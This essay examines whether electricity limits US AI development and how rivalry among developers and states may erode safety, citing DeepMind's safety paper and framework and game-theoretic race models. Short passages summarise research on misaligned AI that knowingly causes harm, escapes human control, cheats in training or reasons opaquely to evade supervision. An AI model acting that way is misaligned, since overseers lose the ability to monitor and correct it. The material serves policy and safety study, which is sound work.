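Most of the arguments for concern come from Washington. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Another CSIS article, *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, warns that power could limit American innovation. The Carnegie Endowment notes that American data-center projects move faster than those in most other countries, but considers the lead fragile because grid limits, permitting rules and political opposition are all getting worse.

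According to White House figures, more than 2,000 GW of new generation was waiting for a grid connection at the end of 2024, but historically only 14 percent of the capacity in such queues gets built. At that rate, the queue would add just over 200 GW by 2030, mostly solar, storage and wind. The average output of these additions would be only 58 GW, well below the growth in demand that the Energy Department expects.

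Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) makes the best argument on the other side. American generation stayed flat for decades mainly because demand did, it says, so the record tells us little about how fast the country can build when customers are willing to pay. It assumes that AI will need a demanding 100 GW by 2030 and looks for that power in three places:

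- **Gas.** Two of the three largest turbine makers plan to produce over 200 GW by 2030. American customers provide 20 to 40 percent of the manufacturers' revenue, which suggests 40 to 80 GW for the United States, of which planners would count on about 80 percent at peak times.
- **Solar.** Another 200 GW at the 2024 rate of building would support perhaps 40 GW of data centers.
- **Flexible demand.** One study found that the existing grid could take 76 GW of new data centers if they cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25 percent, with the cuts spread over about 85 of the busiest hours.

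Together these come to roughly 150 to 180 GW, so Epoch AI's case holds even if a third of that supply never becomes available. But flexible demand is the largest item on most of these estimates and the least tested. Epoch AI concedes that nobody has tried it at close to this scale, and that data-center companies objected when PJM proposed a version that could become mandatory. Without flexible demand, 72 to 104 GW remains, and factories and households will use some of that.

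Its argument about cost is stronger. Chips cost about ten times as much as power, so tripling the price of electricity would raise the combined bill by only 18 percent. xAI's data center in Memphis could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines on site, according to Works in Progress. Turbines are scarce, and Turk said in *One Page Summary of David M. Turk Testimony* that solar, wind and storage were the quickest way to power new data centers.

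Speculative applications make the shortage look worse than it is. In October 2025, data centers were asking to connect 143.5 GW of demand to the Texas grid, far above the grid's record peak of 85.9 GW. Developers often request connections before they have customers, or file for the same project in several places. Power-plant developers do the same, and have withdrawn 72 percent of their requests since 2000, so the White House's 14 percent completion rate is low partly because many projects were never serious. Speculative requests still cause delays, because serious projects have to wait behind them.

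Works in Progress concludes that America has enough electricity but struggles to deliver it to data centers. In Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, Juan Arismendi-Zambrano, a business researcher at University College Dublin, also blames local bottlenecks more than an absolute lack of power. According to Epoch AI, the record capacity of a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which suggests that power has not yet capped the largest projects. The group expects power problems to delay the buildout by months, not years. That seems right for companies that can pay for their own generation, but less so for a smaller developer waiting for grid power in Northern Virginia.

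### Would more power decide who leads?

The claim that power limits the United States while chips limit China is about half right. China's shortage of chips is well documented. In the United States, power is the main limit at some sites and in some years, but at other sites or times the main limit is memory, chips or money.

A large advantage in compute doesn't give a country an equally large advantage in its best models. The United States has about five times as much AI compute as China, yet Google's Kent Walker measured the US lead in months, and the pessimistic forecast for China after the November rule has it nine months behind. Better methods explain part of this. The compute needed in a model's initial training to reach a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months, according to research cited by S&P Global. At that pace, a developer with a fifth of the compute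 could match today's result in about 19 months if it learned all the new methods. The actual gap seems smaller than that, perhaps because of distillation, or because national totals are the wrong comparison.

A single company or project trains each model, so the compute available to that one developer matters most. AI Futures Project expected the leading American company to have 15 to 20 percent of the world's compute in 2026 and 2027. If China put two-thirds of its share into one national project, that project would have 10 percent of the world's compute. The American lead would then be no more than two to one, and a few more gigawatts spread among several American companies would hardly change it.

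It is also unclear what winning would mean. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes that AI development has a finish line, and points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. A lead of several months could still matter a great deal if AI began to improve itself quickly during that time. In that case, the power available during those months would matter, and most of the reactors and long-distance power lines now under discussion would be finished too late to supply it.

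China's electricity supply would matter much more if its own factories could make advanced chips and memory in large numbers. China could then add data centers almost as fast as it could equip them, while American developers were still waiting for grid connections. Expanding the American grid is therefore a reasonable precaution for the 2030s, but in late 2026 access to chips affects the gap between the two countries more than electricity does.

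## What does Google DeepMind say about competitive pressure?

A developer that believes a rival is only months behind may build AI less carefully, whether or not that belief is correct. Google DeepMind researchers raised this concern in April 2025 in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a few weeks after Google put energy first in its advice to the White House. The paper describes how the laboratory means to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. It is more than 100 pages long and mostly about engineering, and its main passages on competition are a few sentences long.

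### Four kinds of risk

Shah and colleagues consider only incidents severe enough to significantly harm humanity. They group the ways such incidents could happen into four areas, based on the kind of remedy each needs.

| Risk area | What happens | Key driver | Focus of the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | Yes |
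| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | Yes |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realizing it | The real world is complex | No |
| Structural risks | People, organizations or AI systems interact in a harmful way, and changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it | "Incentives, culture, etc." | No |

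Google DeepMind's example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. It would be misalignment if the agent knew this and went ahead against its developer's wishes, and misuse if a hacker told it to do so. A structural version might begin with each grid operator handing control to such agents because its neighbors had, until hardly anyone could run a grid by hand. One operator could not prevent this by keeping its own engineers.

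The paper leaves out mistakes because testing and other ordinary safety engineering should prevent most of the severe ones. It also leaves out structural risks because an AI developer can do much less about them. Each structural risk tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution, and people may first have to settle through politics what counts as a solution. Technical work can still help. For example, if engineers learn to train a model to follow any specification, regulators can require models to meet a particular one.

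This does not mean the authors consider structural risks minor. They call technical work only half of the picture and say governance is at least as important.

### Where competition appears in the paper

The paper does not list competition between AI developers as a structural risk, although competition fits its definition of one. If the most careful developer slowed down, the others could carry on, so changing one company's behavior would not remove the danger. Incentives are also the first driver of structural risk that Shah and colleagues name.

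Google DeepMind's section on structural risks does not include competition between developers among its examples. The examples are AI companions that distract people from real relationships, work that no longer gives a sense of achievement, surveillance that helps dictatorships last, a gradual loss of human control over politics and the economy, and AI that upsets the balance of power by making deniable attacks easier. The last example involves rivalry between states, but it concerns how AI affects that rivalry, whereas competitive pressure is the effect of rivalry on how companies build AI.

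In the same section, they add that the cause of a structural risk must act slowly enough that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it. Years of commercial rivalry would meet that condition, but a race lasting a few months between two developers might not.

The authors bring up competition in other parts of the paper, including the extended abstract. There they write that broader agreement on standards and best practices is especially important for preventing a potential "race to the bottom on safety due to competitive pressures". The warning that people usually attribute to Google DeepMind comes from this sentence. The authors hope their paper will help build that agreement.

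The introduction makes a stronger argument under the heading of governance. If one developer races ahead with no regard for safety, "restraint from other developers may not accomplish very much". By this argument, a careful company's caution might achieve little even if competition never led it to lower its own standards. The paper cites earlier work on race dynamics, including a formal model, but sets the issue aside because it needs wider involvement from society.

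Google DeepMind applies the same reasoning to misuse when it discusses the paper's limitations. If two developers offer equally capable models, and one blocks 90 percent of dangerous requests while the other blocks 10 percent, an attacker will use the second. The attacker is hardly worse off if the first developer spends heavily to block 99 percent. Google DeepMind therefore says that all frontier developers, meaning those with the most advanced models, need to adopt the necessary safeguards.

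Google DeepMind also mentions competition when discussing AI mistakes. It considers severe harm from a mistake unlikely, but more plausible in military uses, where the stakes are extreme and competitive pressure could lead commanders to deploy AI despite the risks. As an example of avoiding such uses, it notes that American and Chinese leaders have affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Google's executives usually mention China as a competitor, but here Google DeepMind cites a limit that China's government shares with the United States.

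Apart from the military passage, these statements are about developers rather than countries. They apply as much to Google's rivalry with OpenAI and Anthropic as to the US rivalry with China.

These passages are also warnings, not findings. The authors call the race to the bottom "potential" and give no example there of an AI developer that cut its safety work because of a rival. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, the post that announced the paper, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) call for a coordinated international approach to governance but do not mention a race or competition.

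### The 2019 article behind the idea

For the idea of structural risk, Shah and colleagues cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), which deals with competition much more directly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to dividing AI's dangers into misuse and accidents. Both labels focus attention on the person closest to the harm, whether someone who misused the system or an engineer who built it badly. But in many situations the risk would stay about the same if that person had behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

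They ask two questions about any such risk. The first is how AI changes the situation that people and governments face. If AI helped a country find its enemy's hidden missile submarines, for instance, the enemy might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even though no AI had malfunctioned and nobody had misused one. The second is whether a technology makes competition look more like a winner-take-all contest, which is how race framing encourages people to see it.

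The other question is how existing incentives affect the way people build and use AI. The main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They were afraid that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

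The case shows a company giving up a working safety feature under pressure, which is the behavior the 2025 paper warns about. It is less clear as evidence about competition, because the engineers feared for their own project as well as its standing against rivals. It also involves one car company, and developers of large AI models face different incentives.

As an example involving governments, Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary. Work expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. Each side could sincerely hold that position and still end up with weapons that neither wanted. Within a country, regulators and courts can change the incentives for everyone at once, but no authority can do this for rival states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that coordinated action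 is the only effective policy for some risks, and they cite the Montreal Protocol and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as signs that rivals can coordinate.

Allan Dafoe, who directed a center for AI governance at Oxford University when the article appeared, is also an author of the 2025 paper, so Google DeepMind's team is unlikely to have overlooked competition as a structural cause. It is more likely missing from their examples because nearly all of them answer the first of the 2019 questions, about what AI does to society, while competition between developers belongs to the second.

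The Uber crash also shows why the "structural" label has limited importance. By the 2025 definitions, the crash was not purely structural because leaving the brake on would have prevented the death, although the reasons for turning it off were structural. Shah and colleagues allow for such mixtures and say that their four areas overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay that builds on the 2019 article, also notes that a separate category of structural risks would have vague boundaries. Competitive pressure is best understood as a cause that can make misuse, misalignment and mistakes more likely.

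Calling a risk structural can also make it sound as if nobody is responsible, even though a company that skips a safety test because of a rival has still chosen to skip it. Rohin Shah, the first author of the 2025 paper, wrote in a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that the word "structural" suggests that no specific person or organization was in the wrong.

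### What a hurried developer could cut

Competitive pressure could affect many of the safeguards in the 2025 paper's engineering sections, because they take money or time, or reduce performance. Monitoring users for dangerous requests can be very expensive, slow down a model's answers and block harmless questions. Strong protection against theft can slow development because fewer employees can work directly with the model.

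Some design choices that make AI systems safer may also reduce their performance. A system that writes out its reasoning in plain language is easier to supervise, but Shah and colleagues say that one whose reasoning people can't read might perform significantly better. Developers can also train a system over short horizons and have an overseer approve its plans, which gives it less opportunity to learn elaborate ways of cheating. Shah and colleagues want more research on how much this reduces performance and on whether such methods "can be made competitive".

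They present these as engineering trade-offs and do not predict that rivalry will decide them. But a safeguard that makes a product slower or less capable is an obvious one to remove when a competitor is close. Safeguards that reduce speed and capability less would therefore limit the harm from competitive pressure even if the pressure stayed the same, and a laboratory can work on them on its own.

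### Safeguards that depend on other developers

Google DeepMind puts part of this plan into practice through a safety policy it first published in May 2024. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of that policy, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. Several of its clauses depend on what other developers do, though it does not discuss races by name.

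Google DeepMind's most general statement about competitive pressure is in the overview of its company policy. It calls the safety of frontier AI a global public good and says that its own safeguards will protect society effectively only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection. The same argument appeared earlier in the 2025 paper's introduction. A public good benefits everyone regardless of who provides it, so each company has a reason to leave the work to others.

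Under another clause, Google DeepMind may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when it judges whether a model's remaining risk of misuse is acceptable for release. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has few safeguards, Google's release probably adds little risk, because attackers can already use the rival's model.

This is reasonable for a single release, but it becomes a problem when every developer thinks the same way. If two companies both have weak safeguards, each can point to the other and conclude that its next model makes little difference, even though the public would be much safer if both improved. The clause doesn't oblige Google to relax anything, and the company must also consider how well its safeguards work and how widely it will release the model. But the clause gives a rival's carelessness some weight in Google's decision.

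The rules on theft have a similar feature. They cover a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because a thief who copies them can remove the model's safeguards. For each threshold, Google DeepMind recommends a security level based on a scale from the research organization RAND. But it can accept a lower level, for example if its protection matches or exceeds what other developers give similar models.

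This matters most at the highest threshold, which a model reaches when it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Google DeepMind recommends security level 4 there, because someone who stole the model and had enough compute could quickly build far more powerful AI. It accepts that level 4 may slow innovation considerably and emphasizes that the whole field must adopt it. If other developers protected such models only at level 3, Google could judge level 3 adequate for its own. The policy does not specify whether Google should compare itself with the most careful developer or the least careful one, and only the second comparison would allow a race to the bottom.

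The policy is stricter about misalignment. Google DeepMind does not list rivals' models among the factors for judging safeguards against a model that might escape human control. This makes sense because such a model could do harm inside Google regardless of what other companies had released. However, the rule that allows a comparison of security levels still applies.

These misalignment rules are recent. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The April 2026 version added them, so the company tightened its written policy during a period of intense competition. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the new version an improvement but finds that it still relies on Google's internal judgment, with limited external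 accountability. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a rival's release had influenced a decision.

### The concern that the energy requests have to meet

Shah and colleagues discuss electricity only when they ask whether AI progress will continue. They rely on a 2024 study by Sevilla and colleagues, which examined whether a developer could train a model in 2030 with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That would take data-center sites of 1 to 5 GW, and the study found that enough power would probably be available in the United States. Shah and colleagues conclude that power will not stop training runs from growing at their current pace.

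Google DeepMind's researchers did not expect an electricity shortage to slow the most advanced models, so they were not counting on one to give safety work more time. This is consistent with Google's warning to the White House about energy supply, because Google needs power for much more than its largest training run.

Google DeepMind raises speed as a separate concern from competition. If AI systems take over much of AI research, progress could become so fast that people have very little time to notice problems and respond. Building more data centers might contribute to that speed even if only one developer existed. It would add to competitive pressure only if it changed what developers stand to lose by being careful.

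Google DeepMind's concern, then, is that a developer that expects a less careful rival to get ahead has a reason to cut safety work or release a model sooner, and that its own restraint does limited good unless other developers do the same. An energy request eases this pressure if it reduces what a developer expects to lose by spending another month on testing, or helps developers agree on common standards and keep to them. It adds to the pressure if it increases that expected loss or makes such an agreement harder to reach. A request that does none of these things leaves the pressure unchanged, regardless of how much power it adds.

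## How could more power, or talk of a race, change how carefully AI is built?

A developer can be more careful when it has a comfortable lead, but will take more risks to stay in front if it can't bear to lose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which Google DeepMind cites in its 2025 safety paper, puts both ideas into a short mathematical model. The model doesn't include electricity, but more power can change the size of a lead, and talk of a race can change how bad losing seems.

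### How much safety a leader can afford

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

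A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward that rival. If e is 0, the team values the rival's safe success as much as its own, and if e is 1, it considers that success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has to go below s − d to overtake, so its own AI would work with a probability of just under s − d. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower gets 1 − e from that success. Staying behind is therefore worth s(1 − e), and overtaking pays only if

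s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader can raise its safety level to s = d/e, up to a maximum of 1, before the follower gains by cutting its own safety, where d is the size of the lead and e is the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can raise safety only to 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.25, the same lead allows safety of 0.8. The follower would then have to cut its safety to 0.6 to overtake, which would make winning worth 0.6 to it. Letting the leader win is already worth 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 to the follower, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

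The leader wins in both cases. It gives up safety only to stop the follower from trying to overtake it, so competition can make AI more dangerous even if nobody overtakes the leader.

### Adding power, hostility or more teams

The table starts from a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5. The numbers have no units and describe no real company.

| Change | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
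|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| New power adds 0.1 to the leader's capability | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| New power adds 0.1 to both | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| New power adds 0.1 to the follower's capability | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Race framing raises enmity to 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| The leader gains 0.1 and enmity rises to 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

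Doubling the enmity reduces safety as much as halving the lead. In the last row, a government extends its top developer's lead by half, but safety still falls slightly because the government won support for the policy by making people more afraid of the rival.

The result for equal gains assumes that new power adds the same amount to each side's capability. If it multiplied both sides' capability by the same factor, the gap would widen and the leader could take more safety precautions without falling behind. Armstrong and colleagues don't model compute, so we can't tell from their paper which assumption is right.

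More teams usually raise the chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range in which every value is equally likely. If the range runs from 0 to 0.6, the top team's average lead is 0.2 with two teams and 0.1 with five. At full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 80 to 90 percent.

Knowing how capable each team is can also add to the danger. In the same example, the chance of disaster would be 70 percent instead of 80 if neither of the two teams knew either team's capability, including its own, because neither could react to a close rival. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to hold back. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies can change speed at any time. Each company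 can respond when it sees the other start to sprint, so sprinting is more tempting when the other company would take longer to notice. Their version seems closer to the AI industry, where companies release new models every few weeks or months.

### Domestic rivals, copying and faster research

Armstrong's model treats each competitor as a single team, but the United States has several leading AI companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that "the race to AGI that exists is between predominantly US-headquartered companies".

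Suppose the best American company leads its Chinese rival by 0.3 and the next American company by 0.05, with enmity of 0.5 toward both. It could maintain safety of 0.6 if the Chinese company were its only rival, but the American rival limits it to 0.1. More electricity for the whole country could widen the lead over the Chinese company without changing the lead over the American one. The company may feel less enmity toward a domestic rival, which would allow more safety, although losing a market can threaten a company's survival whichever rival takes it.

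Copying also shrinks a company's lead. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, point out that AI knowledge leaks and that others rapidly copy and distill it. In Armstrong's model this makes AI less safe, because a leader with no lead can't take any safety precautions without falling behind. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches the opposite conclusion for an extreme case. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying, and they would all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, copying is delayed and incomplete, so a company can still profit from being first but can't count on keeping its lead long enough to spend the extra time on safety.

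Gan's model also gives a reason to doubt that equal gains in compute are harmless. In the model, three competing companies divide their compute among capability research, safety research and customers, while AI does much of the work of improving AI. Gan assumes they need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. By Gan's formula, doubling every company's compute would cut this to about 14 months if each still put half into capability research. The companies would then finish with about a fifth less safety knowledge, because in the model this knowledge builds up with time and with the share of compute devoted to safety research.

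That loss depends on a debatable assumption. If doubling the amount of safety compute helped as much as doubling its share, the companies would finish with only about 4 percent less safety knowledge. Armstrong's model leaves out the benefit of more safety compute, since safety in that model only slows a team down.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine what happens when compute gets cheaper for every developer. Each developer divides the compute it buys between performance and safety. More compute improves safety research, but it also produces a more capable system that is harder to make safe. Suppose both kinds of research improve with the square root of compute, and a developer with 4-to-1 odds of avoiding a disaster doubles the compute it uses for each. If the difficulty of making the system safe grows with the square root of its performance,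 the odds improve to about 4.8 to 1. If the difficulty grows with performance to the power of 1.5, they fall to about 3.4 to 1. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for advanced AI.

Unequal access to power could also affect safety. In the same model, a small subsidy to one developer can reduce safety, while a very large one raises it, because the other developers can hardly compete and the favored one can focus on safety. Electricity is a small part of a data center's cost, so an early grid connection would help a company more than cheap power.

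Customers, by contrast, can give AI companies a reason to be more careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that buy access to AI and bear costs when it is unsafe. In the model, these firms will pay more for safer AI, and competition among them generally raises the provider's investment in safety. This incentive should apply to errors and data leaks that cost a customer money. It protects less against a disaster that would hit everyone, because a customer who pays for safer AI gets only a tiny part of the benefit.

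### Whether a leader would use its lead for safety

The usual argument for staying ahead is that a lead allows more time for testing. A developer that is nine months ahead could test its next model for up to nine months and still release it first, while in a close race even one month of testing might put it behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of two countries. Being nearly level pushes both to race, but a country that is well ahead may prefer to pause.

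The developer can use that time only once. After nine months its rival has caught up, so the developer has no lead left when the next dangerous model presents the same problem. Roussel and colleagues also describe a situation they call "Subversion", in which the front-runner pauses and the country behind sees a chance to overtake it by cutting corners.

How the leader got ahead also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that faster development leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability. A developer that gains a year's lead by squeezing two years of progress into one loses a year of that research unless it later pauses for a year. The pause may come at a better time for research, because its researchers can then study the powerful system itself instead of a weaker one.

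The leader in Armstrong's model always takes as much safety as it can without losing the race, but a real leader might prefer to keep racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company starts slightly ahead of a rival that will race regardless. Slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 to the company, and racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so it races for a gain of about 1.5 percent. It would slow down if it expected the rival to do the same after catching up.

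That result comes from the middle of three ranges. When the danger is low compared with the profit from moving faster, the two companies cannot sustain a joint slowdown. When it is high, racing whatever the rival does is no longer a stable strategy. In between, either a joint slowdown or a race can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula for a constant level of danger, fiercer competition for profits widens the range in which a joint slowdown can last, because the companies gain less when both race. Enmity has the opposite effect in Armstrong's model.

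President Trump has used America's lead as an argument for speed. According to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he said on September 26 that the country would not be "putting on brakes". He said people who wanted to do so were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". In Armstrong's model, however, a country with a large lead is best able to slow down.

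A growing lead can also frighten the country that is behind. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that in role-playing games about AI competition, strong safety efforts often failed near the end because the losing state started a conflict to stop its rival from locking in its power. The players were acting out a scenario, so the games can't tell us how likely such a conflict is. But they illustrate a danger that Armstrong's model leaves out, since its follower can only speed up or accept defeat.

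### The argument that race talk is itself dangerous

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished an actual race to develop AI from talk of one. They warned that both carry risks, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

Judging by Armstrong's model, talk of a race could make AI developers less careful in two ways. Warnings about what would happen if a rival won can raise enmity. Claims that the rival is just behind can shrink the lead decision-makers think they have, and they act on that belief even if it is wrong. A leader that is ahead by 0.2 but thinks it is ahead by 0.05 will choose a quarter of the safety its real lead allows. Google's Kent Walker called the contest with China "neck and neck", which is the situation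 in which the model predicts the least caution.

Other writers soon took up the argument. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh and warns that in a race people treat ethical considerations as "impediments" and drop them. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the arms-race narrative rests on a mistaken view of AI's risks and creates new risks.

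More recent critics focus on who benefits. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, technology companies promote the race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Lawfare's contributors describe the same argument being used in a campaign to stop states from regulating AI, in which a lobbyist said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Politicians in both parties also make the argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Republican and a Democratic senator at a hearing on the need to beat China, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asking at the same hearing for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

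An argument can be true even if companies profit from it. Critics make a more important claim, that China is not running the race Americans describe. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, American talk of a race could lead China to start one. They see three dangers in such a race: the United States might lose it, it might lead to war, and people might lose control of the winning AI.

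These sources are less varied than their number suggests. Leonard Dung is an author of three of the 2025 and 2026 papers described here, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the 2018 paper and the research behind Transformer's article. None of this work has measured whether a company or government became less careful after hearing race rhetoric. The claim that such rhetoric reduces care rests on plausible reasoning and on the many speeches in which politicians use the race as a reason to regulate less.

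### The reply that the race is real

Those who believe in the race say its critics underestimate China's ambitions. Transformer quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, took a similar view after a public call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. According to Roussel and colleagues, the institute pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had just announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, and concluded that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

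Alibaba's plan is good evidence that at least one large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but weaker evidence of a national race. In 2026 alone, Alphabet expected to spend nearly four times as much as Alibaba planned. But the critics can't be certain of China's intentions either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* acknowledges that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer its aims from public statements and changes in its rules.

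Another reply, which doesn't depend on China's present plans, is that if losing to an authoritarian rival would be terrible, high enmity is justified and softer language would only leave the country less prepared. Armstrong's model can't show whether this is right because it takes enmity as given and doesn't distinguish a justified fear from an exaggerated one.

How much risk a country should accept to avoid losing depends on how bad it considers catastrophe compared with defeat. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Suppose a country is sure to lose if it pauses and sure to win if it races, unless a catastrophe happens first. If it considers catastrophe only as bad as defeat, racing is the better choice. If it considers catastrophe ten times as bad, the expected harm from racing is 1.5 times the harm from defeat, and it should pause. This comparison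 assumes that pausing removes the risk. If a rival keeps racing just as recklessly, a country that pauses could suffer both defeat and catastrophe.

This is why the formal models disagree. When Roussel and colleagues treat catastrophe as much worse than defeat, they find that a joint halt can serve each country's own interest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes actors who see coming second as infinitely bad. No finite catastrophe can deter them, so they race as if there were no risk. Race rhetoric that presents defeat as the end of American freedom moves its audience toward this view.

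Some experts who worry about an AI race doubt that treaties would stop it. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI and proposes other arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

### Has competition changed safety decisions?

The clearest evidence comes from government policy. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up. The next day, Trump played down the need for regulation because he worried about losing America's edge over China, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He said that "whoever wins with AI wins" and acknowledged that some rules were necessary, but gave no details.

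By November Trump was more open to rules, but still only if they let America keep its lead. When CBS asked him whether the country should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China, he replied, "I don't mind guardrails." But he objected to rules that would leave America in "a deep second position", and claimed that China had none (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). China does regulate AI, including public chatbots, so he understated the restraints on America's rival.

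These remarks show that rivalry with China limits how much regulation the president will accept, but he might not regulate more if the rivalry eased. Trump had long preferred to let technology companies regulate themselves, and he has cited both a large lead over China and the fear of losing it as reasons not to slow down.

Despite their rivalry, the US and Chinese governments held talks on AI in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). In November, Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). Xi's call fits the critics' view that China isn't set on racing, but a country that is behind also has a selfish reason to ask the one ahead to slow down.

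Evidence about decisions inside companies is thinner. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites the safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI and other leading laboratories in 2024 and said that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. They had seen the decisions from the inside, though they had also fallen out with their employers. Their resignations are evidence of the companies' priorities, but they don't establish that a particular rival's progress caused a company to shorten a particular test.

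After Amodei's proposal, Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon voiced support for slowing down, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Competitive pressure would explain why executives who want a slower pace call for a joint slowdown instead of starting one alone. There are other possible explanations, since voicing support doesn't commit a company to anything, and critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front.

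On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It sets no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan's model suggests that such a limit could reduce risk more than extra safety research would. If racing carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, raising every company's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute lowers the risk to about 54 percent. A common limit on capability research, under which the same progress takes 69 months instead of 18, lowers it to about 4 percent.

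Those figures are illustrative. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that the companies in the model would race at the speed he assumed. The comparison between the two policies is more useful than either number. Companies can agree to audits and still gain by moving faster than their rivals, and under the accord they may use any extra compute to do that.

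## Do Google's energy requests ease or add to the pressure DeepMind describes?

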